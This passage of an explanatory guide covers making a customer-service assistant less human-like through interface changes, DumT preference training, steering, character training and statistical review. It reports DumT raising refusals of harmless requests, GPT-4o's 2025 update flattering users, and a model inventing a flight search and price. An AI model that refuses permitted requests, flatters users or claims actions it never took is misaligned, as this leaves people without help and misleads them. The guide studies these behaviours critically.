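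Interface changes can also prevent situations in which a model behaves badly. In February 2023, after Bing Chat had produced hostile messages and declarations of love in long conversations, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. The limit was quick to introduce and needed no retraining, but it cut off people with legitimate long tasks, and Microsoft soon began raising it. A utility company has simpler options, such as replacing the name "Alex" with "Billing assistant", removing the typing dots and keeping an AI label in view.

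### Training on less human-like answers

Training can change a model's default manner, so the company depends less on instructions. The clearest example is DumT, which Cheng and colleagues based on their study of preference data.

They compared the HumT scores of preferred and rejected answers in five datasets, with more than 400,000 examples in total. In all five, the preferred answers were less human-like on average, by about 4% in PRISM and 1% to 2% in the others. The paper's text swaps the two averages for PRISM, but its chart shows that the preferred answers were less human-like, as do Cheng's later slides, *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*. Greetings were the only PRISM topic where the preferred answers were more human-like (by 3%), and that difference was not statistically significant.

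These differences are weak evidence that people dislike a human-like tone. The preferred answers may also have been more accurate or complete, and in one dataset, UltraFeedback, an AI chose between the answers. The result also seems to conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose participants found moderately relationship-seeking chatbots the most engaging. The two results probably differ because people want different things from an answer to a question and from a daily conversation.

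To train the DumT model, Cheng and colleagues selected 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. In one pair, a user asks "how old are you?" The rejected answer is "i am 30 years old", and the preferred one is that the system is an AI without a physical form. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Training Llama 3 8B this way took three hours on one graphics processor.

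On 3,565 test prompts, the DumT model's answers scored significantly lower on HumT than the original model's, and lower than those of a model trained on 500 ordinary preference pairs. Since the researchers used HumT to choose the training pairs, the drop shows that the training worked as intended, but not that users would find the model less human.

Cheng and colleagues also recruited 492 people in the United States to compare answers from the DumT model and the original model. They used 500 prompts for which the DumT answer was noticeably less human-like. For 40% of prompts, most raters preferred the DumT answer, and for 36% most preferred the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people did not mind the plainer style, but the study does not show that they preferred it. One rater objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things", while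 another preferred an original answer as "more human and friendly".

In one published example, the training removed a pleasantry but left flight information that was probably invented and could cost the user money. A user asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna. The original model began by saying it would be happy to help, and listed flights it could hardly have looked up. The DumT model replied "I've searched for the cheapest flights" and listed one at €69.99. The rater preferred this answer because it was less wordy, but the model almost certainly had no access to flight data, so both the search and the price were probably invented.

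### What happened to the model's other abilities

Cheng and colleagues report that DumT reduces human-like tone without lowering performance. They measured performance on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Part of RewardBench | Original model | Trained on ordinary pairs | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
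| Easy chat questions | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Python code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The overall score rose, but training on ordinary pairs also produced more than half of the gain. Some parts of the test are also poor measures of ability. Cheng and colleagues point out that in the mathematics part, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so a model can do well just by preferring answers without "I". They give a similar explanation for the collapse on chat questions, where the better answers tend to be more human-like.

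The last row is more worrying because it suggests that DumT made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions, which training on ordinary pairs did not do. A utility company's customer might ask how to kill the power to one room before changing a light fitting. A refusal would contain very few human-like expressions but might leave the customer working on a live circuit. Any team that trains a model this way should test such questions separately, because the problem did not show in the overall average.

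Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba trained two versions of each of five small models, one more human-like and the other, with the reward reversed, less human-like. The less human-like versions scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points higher on a test of truthfulness, but were 0.2 to 1.6 points less accurate on a test where users often stated an opinion about the answer. These differences are small, and they are between two retrained versions of each model. The researchers chose this comparison because further training of any kind generally made the models worse than the originals, so their results cannot show how much performance an existing model would lose if it were made less human-like.

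### Steering and character training

A company can apply a steering vector, like the one in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, without retraining the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related method called persona vectors. Researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of a trait, then use it to suppress the trait or monitor its strength. Monitoring could help a team notice a change in the model's manner before it becomes obvious in the text.

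Steering holds up better than a prompt against users' requests for another style. In the simulation by Kirk and colleagues, such requests moved a strongly steered model's score by less than 0.25 points. At the strengths used in their trial, most results on 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the original model's. But the vector also changed sycophancy, which was 36.9% at the coldest setting they tested and 88.6% at the warmest. Less flattery is a welcome side effect of a colder setting, but others may be unwelcome. *VSPO* (2026) notes that the results of steering depend heavily on how researchers build the vector, where in the model they apply it and how strongly, and that one vector may affect several traits.

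*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and training as ways to give a model a character. For the training, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas and had a larger model answer questions in character. They trained three small models to favour those answers, then trained them further on 12,000 texts in which the models described themselves or talked to themselves in character. When told to drop any role-play, the prompted models often reverted to a generic assistant. Steering held up well in two of the three models, and training held up best overall.

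Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, which is broadly true for the ordinary personas. The exception is the model Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score on a truthfulness test fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both of the well-meaning personas they tested.

The method might produce a lasting plain manner, but nobody has shown this. The personas tested included sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, and none aimed to be less human-like. The procedure also trains a model on long descriptions of its own character, which could easily lead it to claim to have a self. Arora and colleagues found that training models to express values made their language more human-like whichever value they chose, so a team that trains a "plain and honest" character should measure whether the result is plainer.

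A company that rents its model should probably start with a specific prompt, add a filter for the few claims that are plainly false, and correct the interface. Steering and training require access to the model itself. They are worth the effort mainly when a prompt keeps failing in long conversations, or when users could be harmed if they get the model to ignore its instructions.

### The review cycle

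The team now has to check whether the change works in the product. No published study has tested a complete review procedure for human-like wording, so the cycle below combines separate findings with ordinary statistical practice.

1. Write the criteria. Each entry needs a definition, an example that counts, an example that does not, and the reason for including it.
2. Measure a baseline with the current product before changing anything, and keep the messages so that the team can use them again.
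3. Sample conversations from each main use and each group of users.
4. Include long conversations, and read their later replies.
5. Have two people label the same replies independently, and measure how well they agree.
6. Set the thresholds for release before seeing the results.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the model or the prompt.

The samples need to cover varied messages because a system words its replies differently depending on the message, as Karami and colleagues found with five kinds of prompt. A utility company might sample routine billing questions, complaints, messages from people in debt and conversations that mention illness or bereavement.

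Rare groups need a larger share of the sample than they have in real use, so the overall rate must be corrected by weighting each group by its real share. Suppose conversations with emotional messages make up 5% of the total but half of the sample, and the assistant claims a feeling in 10% of them and in 1% of the rest. The raw rate in the sample is 5.5%, but the true rate in the product is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%. The team should report both the corrected overall rate and the rate for each group, since the overall rate could improve while people in distress get worse replies.

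The percentage of replies on which two reviewers agree can be misleading because some of that agreement is due to chance. Suppose they label 200 replies. Both answer "yes" for 20 and "no" for 160. They disagree on the other 20, with each reviewer answering "yes" for 10 of them. They agree 90% of the time, but each answers "yes" for 15% of replies, so they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (90 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5), or about 0.61. That is good enough for comparing two versions of a product, but the reviewers should still discuss the 20 disagreements and clarify the criteria before they label the next batch.

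The thresholds should cover whether replies meet the customer's needs as well as how they are worded. Otherwise, the team may approve a change that makes replies plainer but less helpful. The utility company could use thresholds like these, which are examples rather than established standards.

| What the reviewers check | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to have had human experiences | None in 3,000 replies |
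| Other claims of feeling | No more than half the baseline rate |
| Admissions of a mistake, when there was one | No rarer than before |
| Correct answers to billing questions | No more than three percentage points below the baseline |
| Harmless questions that the assistant refuses | No more than before |

The sample has to be large enough for the threshold. If the assistant answers about 90% of billing questions correctly, testing 1,000 answers before the change and 1,000 after it gives a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points for the difference. A one-point threshold would be meaningless with that sample, because chance could easily produce a larger difference.

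### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the system claims to be human. If such claims occurred in 1% of conversations, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but can't conclude that it is much lower. In a product with a million conversations, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 cases.

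A handy approximation is that after *n* conversations without a case, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

| Conversations read without finding a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases this would allow in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit applies to each group separately. If only 50 of the 300 conversations involved people in debt, the rate for those customers could still be about 6%. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers notice every case.

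Few teams can read 30,000 conversations. For the most harmful wording, they should also search for cases by running a judge model over far more text than they could read, writing messages likely to elicit it, and following up complaints. A targeted search can find problems that a random sample would miss, but it cannot show how common they are.

### Reading private conversations

An output review means somebody reads what customers typed, and people tell chatbots a great deal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, across all versions of the chatbot. A billing conversation can reveal an illness, a separation or an unpaid debt. Because the review is meant to protect these customers, it shouldn't expose their private information.

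A team can do much of its testing on invented or simulated messages and use real logs only where those fall short, such as for estimating actual rates. Before reviewers see a real conversation, software can replace names, addresses and account numbers with neutral placeholders. This rarely affects the labels, because a system's reply that "Moving house stressed me out too" is false whichever street the customer moved to. Replacing these details does not make the text anonymous, since a customer's story can identify them without a name.

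Some details have to stay because reviewers can't tell an accurate memory from an invented one without the earlier messages and any stored notes the model received. The company should therefore limit who can open the logs, record who does so, and delete the review copies on a fixed date. If it uses another company's judge model, it is sending customers' conversations to that company, and the contract and privacy notice have to allow this. In the EU, data protection law requires a legal basis for the review, limits the data to what the purpose requires, and gives health information extra protection. Reviewers also need to know what to do if they come across someone who seems to be in danger.

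### When an update changes the manner

A product's manner can change even if the company that sells it changes nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's own account of the failure, its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Release thresholds can only catch problems that somebody has thought to measure, so a team should also have people read whole conversations and give them the authority to delay a release.

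Updates can also remove warmth. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users complained that they had lost a friendlier companion. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and about a week after the launch it announced it was making GPT-5 warmer. As when Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play, some users had become attached to a manner the company could change overnight. A company that plans to make an established product less human-like should expect the same reaction and announce the change beforehand.

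These were conspicuous cases, but there is also a gradual trend. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had a judge model score how relationship-seeking the replies were. The average rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The prompts came from a set written to bring out this behaviour, so ordinary billing questions would probably show a smaller rise. Even so, if a company always moves to the newest model, its assistant may become more personal without anyone deciding that it should.

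A company that rents a model should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and run the saved messages through any new version before switching, because the old prompt may not work as well on it. Miller's rules, for example, have published test results for only one model. If the provider updates the model without notice, a small weekly run of the same messages can reveal only large changes. With 1,000 replies before the update and 1,000 after, a rise from 1% to 2% in the share containing some expression is barely distinguishable from chance.

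The criteria also go out of date as people's ideas of what sounds human change. Cheng calls anthropomorphism "a moving target". One person in her research thought that "I" was inherently human but might not always be. Another no longer found friendly stock openings very human-like, because so many AI systems produce them. A team should therefore ask a few users from time to time which wording still makes the assistant seem like a person, and update its criteria to match. It should keep some criteria unchanged so that it can tell whether different results come from changes in the assistant or in the criteria.
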